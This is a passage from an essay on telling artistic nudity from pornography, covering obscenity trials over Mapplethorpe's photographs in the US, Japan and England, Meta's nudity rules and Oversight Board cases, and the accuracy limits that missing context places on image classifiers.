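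That fear is reasonable, and it resembles the point about Voltaire on the flyleaf. But Mapplethorpe wanted viewers to see his sexual pictures and his flowers together and notice how alike they were in form, not to use the flowers as cover. The Cincinnati exhibition displayed them in a grid that invited the comparison. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Gallery acquitted of obscenity charges* (1990), Patrick Murphy, who directed the Philadelphia institute that had organised the exhibition, compared the ruling to judging a film by two minutes of it. Because the trial ended in an acquittal, no higher court reviewed the ruling. An NSFW classifier that scores one file at a time follows Albanese's approach and judges each picture separately, whether or not its makers have considered the question.

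The jurors had seen little art. Most were working-class people from the suburbs, and one of the eight had a college degree. A bailiff took them just inside the door of the centre for less than a minute. The prints had gone to Boston by then, so the jury saw only police photographs and video, a defence lawyer recalls in an account published by the Getty. The defence had sent its experts to the exhibition beforehand so they could describe the prints and how the centre had presented them.

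The prosecutor, Frank Prouty, relied mainly on the pictures and called police officers to confirm that the centre had displayed them. "The pictures speak for themselves," he told the jury (Los Angeles Times, *Jurors Clear Gallery, Director of Obscenity*, 1990). The defence all but conceded that the five photographs were prurient and offensive, and used four days of testimony, largely from curators and critics, to show that they had artistic value. Janet Kardon, who had organised the exhibition, called one explicit close-up "a very ordered, classical composition". In Levinson's terms, the experts were asking the jury to look at the form instead of through it. One critic at the time found such testimony disingenuous, since few people who look at the close-up think first of its symmetry. But artistic value, the third part of the test, was the only part the defence could hope to win, and Mapplethorpe's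 lighting and composition were evidence of it that jurors could see for themselves.

On 5 October the jury acquitted the centre and Barrie on all charges after about two and a half hours. The first vote was seven to one for acquittal. Jurors told the Associated Press, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian, that they found some of the photographs lewd and distasteful but were convinced of their artistic value. The Christian Science Monitor's *The Obscenity Trials* credits the experts with the acquittal. The jurors seem to have kept their own distaste separate from the question of value, as the test requires. They had evidence about Mapplethorpe's standing and methods that someone shown only the five images would not have had.

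### The same photographs in two Japanese books

Japanese judges also consider artistic value. In 1957 the Supreme Court of Japan defined obscene material as material that needlessly excites sexual desire, offends an ordinary person's normal sense of sexual shame and violates good sexual morals. Judges consider how explicit a work is, how much of it is sexual, how the sexual parts relate to its ideas and structure, and whether as a whole it appeals mainly to sexual interest. They also consider how far the work's artistic nature has "moderated" the sexual stimulus, in the court's official translation. Art therefore helps the defence to the extent that it makes the work less arousing, whereas an American jury can acquit a picture that is both arousing and artistically valuable.

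In February 1999 the Supreme Court of Japan voted three to two to uphold a customs notice that barred a Mapplethorpe catalogue from import as obscene. The Whitney Museum in New York had published the catalogue for his 1988 retrospective. The majority explained briefly that some photographs emphasised genitals, through composition and how much of the frame the genitals filled, instead of showing the naked body in a natural state, and that the publisher had bound these photographs into one volume.

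One judge in the majority, Itsuo Sonobe, thought the state should not stop people from importing such a catalogue for themselves if well-known museums had shown the works. But he voted for the ban because customs officers could not reliably tell a private copy from stock for sale. The two dissenters considered the catalogue's purpose and readers. Its essays were specialised, it was likely to interest admirers of photography, and Tokyo bookshops had openly sold the same volume since 1992 without prosecution. They also argued that public standards had changed, pointing to magazines that had printed nudes with visible pubic hair since about 1991. They thought customs officers had no authority to ban a book when it was hard to determine whether it was obscene.

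Seven months after that ruling, the director of a Japanese publishing firm flew home from the United States with a copy of *Mapplethorpe*. His firm had published the photograph collection in Japan, and he had taken the copy with him from there. Customs declared it obscene, and he sued. According to a judgment published by the Courts of Japan, the trial court ruled in his favour because the book had circulated purely as art. The Tokyo High Court reversed that decision, but in 2008 the Supreme Court overturned the High Court's ruling and cleared the book by four votes to one.

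The English text of this judgment, the Supreme Court of Japan's *2003 (Gyo-Tsu) 157*, concedes that all 20 disputed photographs emphasise male genitals. The majority nevertheless gave several reasons for clearing the book:

- Critics regarded Mapplethorpe as a leading photographer, and the editors had selected the pictures to survey his whole career.
- The publisher expected buyers with a strong interest in photography or modern art.
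- The disputed photographs appeared on 19 of 384 pages, or about 5%.
- They were black and white and did not directly show intercourse.

The books in the two cases shared only three distinct disputed images, although press reports and commentary can give the impression that the court condemned a set of pictures and then cleared the same set. Five of the 20 photographs in the later case matched ones in the earlier catalogue. According to the Japanese text from the Supreme Court of Japan, these were numbers 2, 7, 18, 19 and 20, and the last two were reduced copies of 7 and 2.

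Even with only three images, the comparison is unusual because the two cases involved the same pictures but had different results. It is a poor test of context, though, because the majority distinguished the cases by both the composition of the books and the dates of the customs decisions, and a completely different panel of five judges heard the second case. The majority also cleared the book containing the three images without saying that the images themselves were innocent, so neither ruling settles how a single photograph should be labeled on its own.

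The dissenting judge, Yukio Horigome, objected to this. He read the 1999 decision as holding that each photograph was obscene and made any book containing it obscene. He also quoted the 1957 judgment, which upheld convictions over a translation of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Under that judgment, obscenity depends on the work and not on the author's intentions, and a work can be both artistic and obscene. Horigome thought the majority had given Mapplethorpe's reputation too much weight. The majority treated the case as close, and refused to award damages because the customs officer's decision, though wrong, had not been unreasonable.

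A later case limited how much context Japanese judges may consider. The artist Megumi Igarashi had sent a three-dimensional scan of her own genitals to people who helped fund her work. She said she wanted to rid the subject of its indecent associations, and recipients could use the data to make their own art. According to the official summary of the Supreme Court's July 2020 ruling, reproduced by the lawyer Nakayama (2023), judges should look only at the image that visual data produce when deciding whether art has softened its sexual effect. Igarashi's aims did not justify distributing the scan. The lower courts had, however, acquitted her of displaying decorated plaster casts of the same part of her body. In Japan, visible artistic treatment can therefore help an image far more than an explanation of why the artist made it.

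### England's public good defence

In England and Wales, a jury under the Obscene Publications Act 1959 first decides whether an article, taken as a whole, tends to "deprave and corrupt" the people likely to encounter it. If it does, the publisher still has a defence under section 4 by proving that publication was for the public good because it served science, literature, art, learning or "other objects of general concern". Both sides may call experts on the article's merits.

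The defence depends on how the picture is published as well as on its merits. The same print might be easier to justify in a scholarly catalogue than in a flyer, because the likely readers would differ, and so would the good that publication does them. In a 1968 case about the novel *Last Exit to Brooklyn*, the Court of Appeal said jurors should weigh how many readers the book would tend to corrupt, how strongly and in what way, against the strength of its merits. An American jury that finds serious value does not have to weigh that value against the work's tendency to corrupt.

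The most famous use of the defence was the 1960 trial of Penguin Books over *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, in which 35 witnesses testified for the publisher. The jury acquitted Penguin, but jurors give no reasons, so nobody knows whether they thought the novel was harmless or harmful but justified. Verdicts are therefore hard to use as labels, because an English acquittal can mean either of these things, and an American one can mean that the prosecution failed on any part of the test.

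Mapplethorpe's work almost became a test case in England too. In 1997 police took a University of Central England library book of his photographs after a student had photographed some of its pages for coursework. The university refused to destroy the book, and in 1998 prosecutors decided not to bring charges, so no jury had to apply section 4.

A newer English law explicitly addresses the question that divided the parties in Cincinnati. Under the Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008, which bans possession of certain extreme pornography, an image that would be pornographic on its own may not count as pornographic if it belongs to a series, because of its place in the narrative. The ban also exempts films that the national film board has classified. But a clip from such a film can lose the exemption if it appears to have been extracted mainly for sexual arousal, even though every frame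 in it is also in the legal film.

### What a court needs besides the picture

| | United States | England and Wales | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | The whole work; each photograph in Cincinnati | The whole article | The whole book in the import cases |
| Place and date | Current local standards for prurience and offence | The likely audience | Current standards of Japanese society |
| Expert opinion | Allowed but not required | Allowed on the article's merits | Critics' opinion of the artist counted in 2008 |
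| Manner of publication | Can count against the seller | Part of the public good defence | Editing and intended buyers counted in 2008 |
| Effect of artistic value | Prevents a finding of obscenity | Can justify publishing an obscene work | Can reduce the sexual stimulus |

A model could receive most of these inputs as text, but it could not recover them reliably from an image file. The least obvious input is the unit of judgment. Someone has to decide whether the "whole" is a photograph, a page, a book or an exhibition before judging whether it has value, and the Cincinnati and Tokyo judges chose differently for works by the same artist.

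The way a work is published can help the prosecution as well as the defence. The Georgia law quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Jenkins* treated material that was not otherwise obscene as obscene if a seller marketed it purely for its prurient appeal. In 1966 the Court upheld a publisher's conviction partly because of how he marketed his publications, noting that he had tried to mail them from the towns of Intercourse and Blue Ball, Pennsylvania. Rea similarly holds that a copy's expected use helps determine whether it is pornography.

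Community standards change, so a model trained on verdicts from 1990 might not learn today's standards. American prosecutors have brought few obscenity cases over adult material since the 1990s, partly because they turned their attention to child sexual abuse. As explicit material became common, it also became harder to prove that a picture went beyond what a community accepts. Museums now show Mapplethorpe's five sadomasochistic photographs at little legal risk.

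The American test still had three parts when the Supreme Court decided *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* in June 2025. The Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The law adapts the test so that the material must lack serious value "for minors". An image can therefore be fully protected for adults but restricted for a fifteen-year-old. In May 2025, Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill that would change the federal definition of obscenity more substantially, by replacing community standards and patent offensiveness with a test of whether the depiction has the "objective intent" to arouse. The bill kept the exception for serious artistic value.

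### Where age and consent matter more than art

Artistic value matters much less when an image sexualises a child. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the US Supreme Court allowed states to ban sexual images of children even when the images are not obscene, because making them harms the child. That harm is the same whether or not the image has artistic merit. According to the passage Albanese quotes, jurors in such cases need not find that the material is prurient or patently offensive, and they need not consider the work as a whole.

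Nudity alone does not make a picture of a child illegal under this rule, which leaves room for family photographs and some art. But it is unclear where the line falls, and artistic purpose is a weak defence. The Cincinnati defendants benefited from exceptions in Ohio's law for parental consent and for genuine artistic purpose, but federal law has neither exception. Since the trial, museums have grown reluctant to show the two portraits of children, even as the five photographs of adults have become acceptable. In January 2025, police in Fort Worth, Texas, removed several of Sally Mann's photographs of her own children from a museum exhibition. A grand jury declined to bring charges.

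English law excludes even more context. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "indecent" photographs of children and contains no public good defence. In 1988 the Court of Appeal held that the photographer's motive is irrelevant to whether a picture is indecent, although the child's age is relevant. For images made without a real child, American law relies more on obscenity, so a drawing's artistic value can still matter. But federal law also defines a computer-generated image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from an image of a real minor in sexually explicit conduct.

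With intimate images of adults, the main question is whether the person shown consented. Under the US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, knowingly publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent can be a crime. For a real photograph of an adult, the prosecution must show, among other things, that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that publication caused harm or was meant to. The crime does not cover matters of public concern or what someone voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting, so a professional model's published nude would normally fall outside it. The Act has exceptions for medical, scientific and educational purposes, but none specifically for art.

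The Act also covers "digital forgeries", which it defines as intimate images made with AI or other technology that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic image. A photorealistic fake of a celebrity meets this definition even if it is carefully composed, but an obvious oil painting does not. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The requester must identify the image and state in good faith that it was published without consent, and the platform does not have to assess the image's artistic merit.

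In England, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to intentionally create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent and without reasonably believing that they consent. Someone who makes such an image with an image generator can commit the offence even if they never show it to anyone. A defendant can plead a reasonable excuse.

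## Why have platforms removed famous nudes?

Social networks judge far more nudes than courts do, under their own rules and with much less time for each picture. According to *Art Censorship on Social Media*, a project page from the Spanish research foundation ELLIS Alicante, companies leave almost all these decisions to AI because there are so many posts.

A removal can involve four steps: the company writes a rule, a classifier or another user flags a post, a moderator may review it, and the person who posted it may appeal. A classifier makes a mistake if it removes a painting the rule allows, but not if it removes a photograph the rule forbids, whatever museums think of the photograph. Many well-known cases are poor evidence about image models because nobody outside the company knows which step led to the removal.

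### Courbet, the Venus of Willendorf and Rubens

In 2011 Facebook closed the account of Frédéric Durand-Baïssas, a French primary schoolteacher who had posted a photograph of Gustave Courbet's *L'Origine du monde* (1866). The painting, which belongs to the Musée d'Orsay in Paris, shows a woman's genitals and torso up close. Durand-Baïssas sued for €20,000, the return of his account and an explanation. Facebook argued that only Californian courts could hear the case, but a Paris appeal court disagreed in February 2016.

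At the hearing two years later, Facebook's lawyers avoided the subject of art and called the matter "a mere case of contractual termination", according to *Paris court hears arguments in Facebook censorship case* (Stapley-Brown, 2018). They said the teacher had broken the site's rules by using a pseudonym and had not proved that the painting led to the closure. *French court makes mixed ruling in Courbet 'censorship' case* (Stapley-Brown, 2018) reports that the judges found Facebook at fault for closing the account without reasonable notice or reasons, but dismissed all the teacher's demands. They wrote that the evidence "does not demonstrate with the necessary rigour" that the painting was the cause, as quoted in *French court throws out Facebook 'censorship' case* (Artdaily, 2018). The dispute ended in August 2019. According to *Long-running Facebook battle over censored Courbet painting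 gets happy ending* (Harris, 2019), the teacher's lawyer said Facebook had agreed to donate to a street art association.

Although this is the best-known case of a platform censoring a nude, nobody has established that the platform closed the account because of the image. The court found that the platform had failed to give notice and reasons, and published reports don't show whether a classifier, a complaint or the user's pseudonym led to the closure.

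The lawsuit's effect on Facebook's rules is also uncertain. Harris (2015), in *Facebook now likes nudity—but only in art*, reported that the site's standards now allowed photographs of paintings and sculptures of nude figures. Facebook would not say whether the French case had prompted the change. *Censored, from the Archives*, a history by the artists' campaign Don't Delete Art, says instead that Facebook began to allow nudity in painting and sculpture in 2018, in response to the ruling.

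Don't Delete Art recounts that in 2018 Facebook removed a picture of the Venus of Willendorf, a roughly 30,000-year-old stone figurine of a woman. Laura Ghianda, an Italian arts activist, had posted it. After the Natural History Museum in Vienna, which displays the figurine, protested, Facebook apologised and said that it makes an exception for statues. The written rule therefore already allowed the picture, and the mistake was in applying it. Stapley-Brown attributed the mistake to Facebook's algorithms, but in its reported apology Facebook did not say whether a classifier or a moderator was responsible.

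Facebook's advertising rules may explain why it rejected nudes by Rubens. In 2018 the Flemish tourist board complained that Facebook was rejecting advertisements that showed them, and ELLIS Alicante lists his paintings among the works the site has blocked. Meta, Facebook's parent company, holds advertisements to a stricter standard than ordinary posts. Its current advertising rule, *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, bars nudity "even where otherwise permitted", with some exceptions for art and health. If a similar rule applied in 2018, rejecting the tourist board's advertisements was consistent with policy, and a more accurate classifier would also have rejected them.

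In 2021 Vienna's tourist board used such disputes to advertise the city. Together with the Natural History Museum, it opened an account on OnlyFans, a subscription site known mainly for sexually explicit images, and displayed the Venus there. The account was a protest against removals elsewhere, so this case has no failed step of its own. The Viennese museum chose the venue itself, whereas Pornhub had listed the Prado's Rubens that summer without the Prado's agreement. On Rea's definition, the pictures would still not have been pornography, since hardly anyone could have expected most of their audience to use them as pornography.

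### Meta's rule for photographs and paintings

Meta's current rule for posts, as published in November 2026, depends first on how the image was made. The policy, *Adult nudity and sexual activity*, allows "real-world art", such as paintings and sculptures, subject to age limits and warning labels. It bans most nudity in photographs, digital images and AI-generated images, whether or not they look realistic.

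| What the image shows | Photograph, digital or AI image | Real-world art |
|---|---|---|
| Genitals or female nipples as the focus | Removed, with exceptions such as breastfeeding and protest for nipples | Adults only, with a label |
| Explicit sexual activity | Removed | Adults only |
| Sexual activity with only contours visible | Adults only | Adults only |
| Genitals in a medical or health context | Label | Label |
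| Sadomasochistic fetish with other sexual indicators | Removed | Removed |

Under this rule, adults could see *The Three Graces* behind a label, along with most of Schiele's drawings, which Maes considers both pornography and art. Mapplethorpe's photographs of genitals would be banned, even though museums exhibit them. Two conflicting clauses could apply to Hokusai's print of the fisherwoman and the octopus. One bans even real-world art of a fetish involving bestiality, while the other lets adults see art that depicts bestiality if the post is neutral about it or condemns it and the people and animals are not real.

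The rule also treats a nude in charcoal differently from the same nude drawn on a tablet. According to slides described in Hyperallergic's *Leaked Document Lays Out Facebook's Policy on Sex and Nudity in Art*, Facebook wanted to remove "a lot of very sexual digital nudity", but the rule also caught a growing amount of nonsexual digital art. Facebook acknowledges in one slide that handmade art is hard to tell from digital work. The examples of acceptable content include pictures in which "paper is clearly present".

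Meta's decisions would therefore make misleading training labels for the distinction between artistic nudity and sexual content. A classifier that reproduced them perfectly would learn to recognise the medium of an image, and sometimes the presence of a sheet of paper. It would let adults see a painting of sex but reject a non-sexual nude photograph.

Facebook has allowed some famous photographs as exceptions after a public outcry. In 2016 it removed Nick Ut's *The Terror of War*, which shows a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, after Norway's prime minister posted it. According to Don't Delete Art, Facebook first replied that it was difficult to allow a photograph of a nude child in one instance and not in others. It later let people share the picture. Since Facebook initially defended the removal, its rule or its staff's reading of that rule was at least partly at fault, even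 if a classifier found the post.

Five years later Instagram removed Javier Jaén's poster for Pedro Almodóvar's film *Madres paralelas*, in which a lactating nipple looks like a crying eye. Jaén said the company had told him that its technology couldn't distinguish the context. This suggests the poster was detected automatically, but his account is the only evidence. Instagram restored the poster after criticism and said it made exceptions where there was "clear artistic context". Meta's current rule has no such general exception for photographs, and Don't Delete Art complained in 2023 that the company had not explained how a photographer could qualify for one.

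Betty Tompkins paints close-ups of sex that look like photographs, and Instagram deleted her account in 2019. Don't Delete Art says that platforms still mistake hyperreal paintings for photographic nudes, but it does not say whether this happened to Tompkins. A rule based on medium is hard to apply to her work because a small reproduction may not show that it is painted. A caption listing the materials would help if the system used it and treated it as accurate.

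*La David*, a nude sculpture by the Italian artist Jago, should have been a much easier case. In August 2025, Italian newspapers reported that Meta had blocked images and videos of it and restricted the artist's account. OECD's *Meta's AI Moderation System Censors Artistic Nude Content by Sculptor Jago*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, collects these reports under AI-generated summaries. They attribute the flags to Meta's algorithm, and one adds that a human makes the final decision. They do not establish whether a human did so in this case, or the outcome of any appeal.

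Deleting a picture of the sculpture for nudity alone would have contradicted Meta's rule, but showing it to fewer people might not have. Meta had added new restrictions for under-18s that May, and its rule now prevents them from seeing art that focuses on nudity. Some of what an artist experiences as censorship may be the intended effect of this age limit.

### Why Meta removes by default

Meta gives two reasons for restricting nudity. Some users may be sensitive to it because of their age or cultural background, and some of the people depicted may be children or may not have agreed to publication. The second reason explains why Meta removes sexual imagery by default, since a moderator who sees a photograph of an unclothed stranger usually cannot check the person's age or consent.

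This concern explains the split between paintings and photographs better than any theory of art. A painted goddess may not depict a real person whom publication could harm. Some do, such as Peter Lely's Venus, which was a portrait of Nell Gwynne, but consent is rarely an urgent question for a painting from 1650. Realistic AI images can impersonate a living person, so it makes sense to treat them like photographs. The same reasoning does little to justify removing a digital drawing of an obviously invented figure.

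The number of posts makes it harder to examine each one individually. In one case from 2024, a Meta classifier sent a video for human review, but nobody reviewed it until its audience had grown and the classifier had flagged it again. Meta has also said that a person reviews appeals against nudity removals unless the company lacks the capacity.

The Oversight Board, an outside body that can overrule Meta on individual posts, has criticised the argument from consent. It notes that separate Meta rules already ban non-consensual and child sexual images, and it wants the company to enforce those rules instead of removing too much adult nudity. Users would then get a more honest reason for a removal, but moderators would still find it hard to tell whether the person in a photograph had consented.

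Leaving images up can also do harm. In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to keep up a video that impersonated a woman, and asked for stronger protection for private people targeted with sexualised deepfakes. A company that relaxes its nudity rule to allow art has to consider what other content the change would allow.

### The Oversight Board on automated removal

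The Oversight Board's main nudity cases concern health, gender and culture, but they reveal much more about the removal process than the art cases do. In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink picture containing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms. Five showed uncovered female nipples, which Facebook's rule expressly allowed for breast cancer awareness. According to the Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, a classifier trained to identify nudity removed the post automatically. The context was in the image itself, but the classifier failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top left.

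The user appealed, but the Board could not be sure that a human ever considered the appeal. Facebook discovered the error only after the Board chose the case. It restored the post in December, after the October awareness campaign had ended. Facebook then argued that there was nothing left to decide, and that it made no difference whether a machine or a person had removed the post.

The Board disagreed on both points. It accepted that platforms need automation to find posts that may break their rules, but held that removing nudity automatically without safeguards was disproportionate. Because Facebook restricts female nipples and not male ones, the Board thought inaccurate enforcement would mainly affect women. It recommended better detection of text in images, notices that tell users when a machine made the decision, and a right of appeal to a human. It also asked for continuous audits of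 a representative sample of automated removals. If these audits were published, outsiders could learn what share of the removals are wrong, a figure they now lack.

Meta agreed that it could do more to stop its models from removing permitted nudity. By July 2021 it had improved Instagram's detection of breast cancer context in text. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that over 30 days in early 2023, this helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the system would previously have removed. Detecting context in the text evidently changed how the system handled the images. The figure does not show how many of those posts the reviewers kept, or how many permitted posts the system still removed automatically.

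Similar errors continued. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers 15 posts from October and November 2024 that Meta had removed and then restored after the Board raised them. Six used illustrations instead of photographs. The Board thought Meta had never properly addressed the proposed audit, and Meta had declined to guarantee an appeal to a human.

Fifteen errors that reached the Board cannot establish an error rate. ArtsHub's *Meta nipple censorship decision overturned* reports that between April and June 2022, Instagram restored the content in 21% of the nudity and sexual activity removals that users appealed. ArtsHub takes this as a sign of many false positives, and it may be. But the figure could be higher or lower than the error rate for art, because users choose which removals to appeal and the figure covers all kinds of content removed under the rule.

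In January 2023 the Oversight Board examined Meta's rule on nudity rather than the classifier that enforces it. The Board overturned the removal of two posts that showed transgender and non-binary people with bare chests. Meta's automated systems had repeatedly flagged the posts, although the posts broke no rule. Some exceptions required moderators to assess the extent and nature of scarring, and the Board called the policy "unworkable in practice". It recommended new criteria that would not discriminate by sex or gender. Meta committed to an internal human rights review in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*.

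Human reviewers upheld both removals described in the Oversight Board's *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025). In the first case, a classifier removed a visitor's photograph of two bare-breasted Himba women in Namibia, and a reviewer confirmed the removal on appeal. In the second, reviewers removed a video of Himba people dancing and then upheld their decision. Both captions mentioned the Himba, but the public rule had no exception for traditional dress, so the captions could not have changed the decisions. Meta had an unpublished exception that only its policy teams could apply, and ordinary moderators had no instructions to refer posts to them.

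Two other posts stayed up, one from a Brazilian political party and one from a German newspaper. Both accounts were in a programme that gives posts extra layers of review. The Oversight Board noted that people without such status or a contact at Meta have great difficulty reaching the teams that can grant an exception.

The Board ordered Meta to restore the Himba posts. The women in the photograph looked straight at the camera, and the post included other photographs of them with the person who shared it, which the Board took as signs of consent. A majority ordered the newspaper's post removed because the article was about parenting in a Mayan village in Mexico, but the bare-breasted woman in its photograph appeared to belong to the Karo people of Ethiopia. By the majority's reasoning, the same photograph might have been acceptable beside an article about Karo customs. To make that judgment,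 a model would have to identify the picture's origin and compare it with the text. A minority thought the mismatch was a minor mistake that harmed nobody.

Meta complied with the rulings. It said in *Posts Containing Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025) that it would explore including details of its unpublished exception in the public rule, but the November 2026 version of the rule still does not mention the exception. Meta had warned the Board that its enforcement technology made new exceptions difficult. The Board answered that moderators and machines already had to distinguish other kinds of permitted nudity, such as nudity in protests.

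### What censored artists report

Artists have pressed Meta to extend its art exception to photography. In 2019 the National Coalition Against Censorship and the photographer Spencer Tunick gathered 125 naked people outside Facebook's New York offices, who covered their nipples and genitals with printed photographs of male nipples, which Facebook's rules allowed. Three days later Facebook agreed to meet artists and curators. The coalition and several other groups founded Don't Delete Art in 2020 to campaign for clearer rules and better appeals.

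In 2022 Instagram made it easier to appeal and added a page that shows users whether their account is at risk. But The Art Newspaper (2022) reported that artists were receiving notices for "Adult Sexual Solicitation" instead of the usual nudity notices. This accusation is more serious because it concerns the artist's intent as well as the picture's content.

*Exposed or Erased* (Riccio, Hofmann and Oliver, 2024), the fullest interview study, draws on semi-structured interviews with 14 visual artists who had experienced censorship online. The researchers asked about removals and about shadow-banning, in which a platform hides or demotes posts without making this obvious. The artists described professional, emotional and financial harm, as well as effects on their art.

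Riccio and colleagues conclude that platforms should treat art as a special case, be more open about their decisions and give artists a way to challenge them. They also call for better education and for governance that involves more than the companies. Lingg interviewed five artists in Austria and Germany for *Caring about queer-feminist artists on social media*, which also criticises the platforms' opaque decisions and the harassment that artists face on the platforms.

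These studies can identify kinds of harm, but not how common they are. All 14 artists had already experienced censorship, and there was no comparison group of artists who post nudes without trouble. People with strong grievances may also be more willing to give an interview. The researchers also have ties to the campaign. In *Human aesthetics under the representational power of Artificial Intelligence*, Riccio (2025) thanks the Don't Delete Art team for its collaboration and support. These ties are a reason to look for evidence from other samples, though they do not discredit the artists' accounts.

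Reports of shadow-banning need particular care because an artist whose audience shrinks, unlike one who receives a removal notice, has to guess whether the platform acted. ELLIS Alicante acknowledges that users find it hard to tell whether a platform is blocking their posts or other people are uninterested. Dazed reports a complaint that Instagram perpetually shadow-bans the Tom of Finland Foundation, which promotes erotic art, but an outsider cannot tell whether the cause is a hidden penalty, an age limit or a change in what followers like. To measure how often a classifier wrongly flags art, researchers need to run it on a known set of images, as Riccio et al. did in a separate study that used censored works from an activist organisation.

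## How much of the distinction can be seen in the picture itself?

Some of a classifier's mistakes are unavoidable because the picture does not contain the information needed to classify it. In *Notes and Fragments*, Mag Uidhir describes two recordings of a couple having sex. A security camera happens to capture one, and a psychology department makes the other to study sexual behaviour. Both look exactly like typical pornography, but on Mag Uidhir's account neither is, because nobody made them to arouse an audience. A model that sees only the frames has no way to distinguish these recordings from pornography.

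Online, the change is often in the other direction, and private pictures come to be treated as pornography. *A Slippery Slope of Nakedness* (2025), a study of gay and bisexual men who exchange nude photos, describes how pictures passed on outside the original conversation circulate "as if they were porn". Rea thinks that making an explicit photograph for a spouse does not make someone a producer of pornography. But a copy of the file on a pornographic site could still be pornography.

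### The accuracy limit

Cases like these limit the accuracy of any model that sees only the image. Let x be an image, y its correct label and h(x) the label the model gives it. The same image may appear many times, with different correct labels.

1. The model is right about an appearance of x when y = h(x), so its chance of being right on x is P(y = h(x) given x).
2. Since h(x) is only one of the possible labels, this chance cannot exceed the probability of the most likely label, max P(y given x).
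3. Overall accuracy is the average of these chances over all images, so it cannot exceed the average over x of max P(y given x).

A model that always picks the most likely label reaches the limit on accuracy. More training data or a larger network can bring a model closer to this limit but cannot raise it. The error rate at the limit is the Bayes error, which *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) defines as the lowest achievable error rate for a given distribution of data.

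Suppose a picture appears 70 times as art and 30 times as pornography. A model given only the picture is most accurate if it always labels it "art", which is right 70% of the time. If it instead chose "art" at random 70% of the time and "pornography" the other 30%, it would be right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. But the most accurate model misses every pornographic appearance, so a platform that prioritizes catching them might accept lower accuracy.

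Most pictures are probably easier than this. Suppose that for 90% of images the pixels make one label 99% likely, and for the other 10% they make it only 60% likely. The limit is then

0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.951, or 95.1%.

Out of 1,000 images in this collection, the best possible model would get 49 wrong because the pictures lack the necessary context. A classifier that scored 80% would get 200 wrong, so missing context would not explain most of its errors. But 40 of the 49 unavoidable errors would be among the 100 hard images. If those are also the images that people argue about, a model can have excellent average accuracy and still be little use in a dispute.

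All these percentages are invented, and the true limit depends on which line the model is meant to learn. For a rule against visible genitals, the limit is close to 100%, since one can usually see whether a picture breaks it. The limit is lower for Rea's definition, which depends on how each copy is expected to be used. The limit also depends on where the images come from. In a museum's own archive, the picture in the first example would always be art, so a model could label it perfectly without understanding anything about it.

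### What context adds

If a model also receives some context z, such as the venue, its limit becomes the average of max P(y given x and z). This is never lower than the limit for the image alone, because the model could always ignore z. Whether it is higher depends on whether z ever changes the best answer. Here are two ways in which the 100 appearances of the first picture might divide:

| Context | As art | As pornography | Best answer | Number right |
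|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Museum or gallery page | 58 | 2 | Art | 58 |
| Any other page | 12 | 28 | Pornography | 28 |
| **Limit with the venue** | | | | **86%** |
| Long caption | 45 | 15 | Art | 45 |
| Short caption | 25 | 15 | Art | 25 |
| **Limit with caption length** | | | | **70%** |

Caption length carries some information, since 75% of the copies with long captions are art, compared with 62.5% of those with short ones. But "art" is the best answer for both, so knowing the length does not improve accuracy. Knowing the venue does, because it changes the best answer for some copies.

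The numbers also hold only if people keep writing captions as they do now. People who want to get pornography past a filter can call it a figure study, and if many do, captions will become less informative. A higher limit only makes better answers possible, and experiments are needed to show whether vision-language models use the context they receive.

Place and date matter most when the standard varies. If one city accepts a photograph and another does not, and half the labels in a dataset come from each, the best possible accuracy from the image alone is 50%, but a model also given the city could be right every time. A researcher who treated the disagreement as noise and took a majority vote would lose the information that determines the label. *Miller* makes this kind of variation part of American law.

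A dataset may need two dates for each picture. The year the artist made it bears on its correct category, if Walton is right about origins, and the year someone judged it determines which community standards applied. Eaton, in *A Lady on the Street but a Freak in the Bed*, calls the European tradition "chock-full of art that looks a lot like pornography". To reproduce the line Eaton describes in sixteenth-century Italy, a model would need information about who could obtain an engraving, and when.

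A developer can also supply the standard directly. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a benchmark for image filters, applies seven policies to nudity, including a strict family standard, a medical reference, a lingerie shop, a dating app and a museum archive. It treats some features, such as swimwear, as "triggers" that may count against an image, and an artistic context as an "exemption" that can soften a rule under selected policies. Written policies are also more useful than dates when standards change, because a model trained on labels up to 2026 cannot work out the standards of 2030 from the date alone, but somebody can give it the new rules.

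### When abstaining beats guessing

A model that lacks the context could decline to answer. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) traces this option to papers that C. K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining. If the most likely label has probability p, the average penalty for guessing it is 1 − p, so the model should abstain when p is below 1 − c.

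*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates Chow's rule with c = 0.2, which means the model should answer only if it is at least 80% sure. It would therefore abstain on the picture that is art 70% of the time. *Answer or Abstain* assigns a penalty of 1 to an abstention and K to an error, so K = 5 gives the same rule. For a platform, K could be the number of human reviews it would pay for to avoid one mistake.

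In the collection with the 95.1% limit, guessing on all 1,000 images gives a total penalty of 49. With c = 0.2, abstaining on the 100 hard images adds 20 and the other 900 still produce 9 errors, for a total of 29. If c were 0.5, the total would be 59, and guessing would be better.

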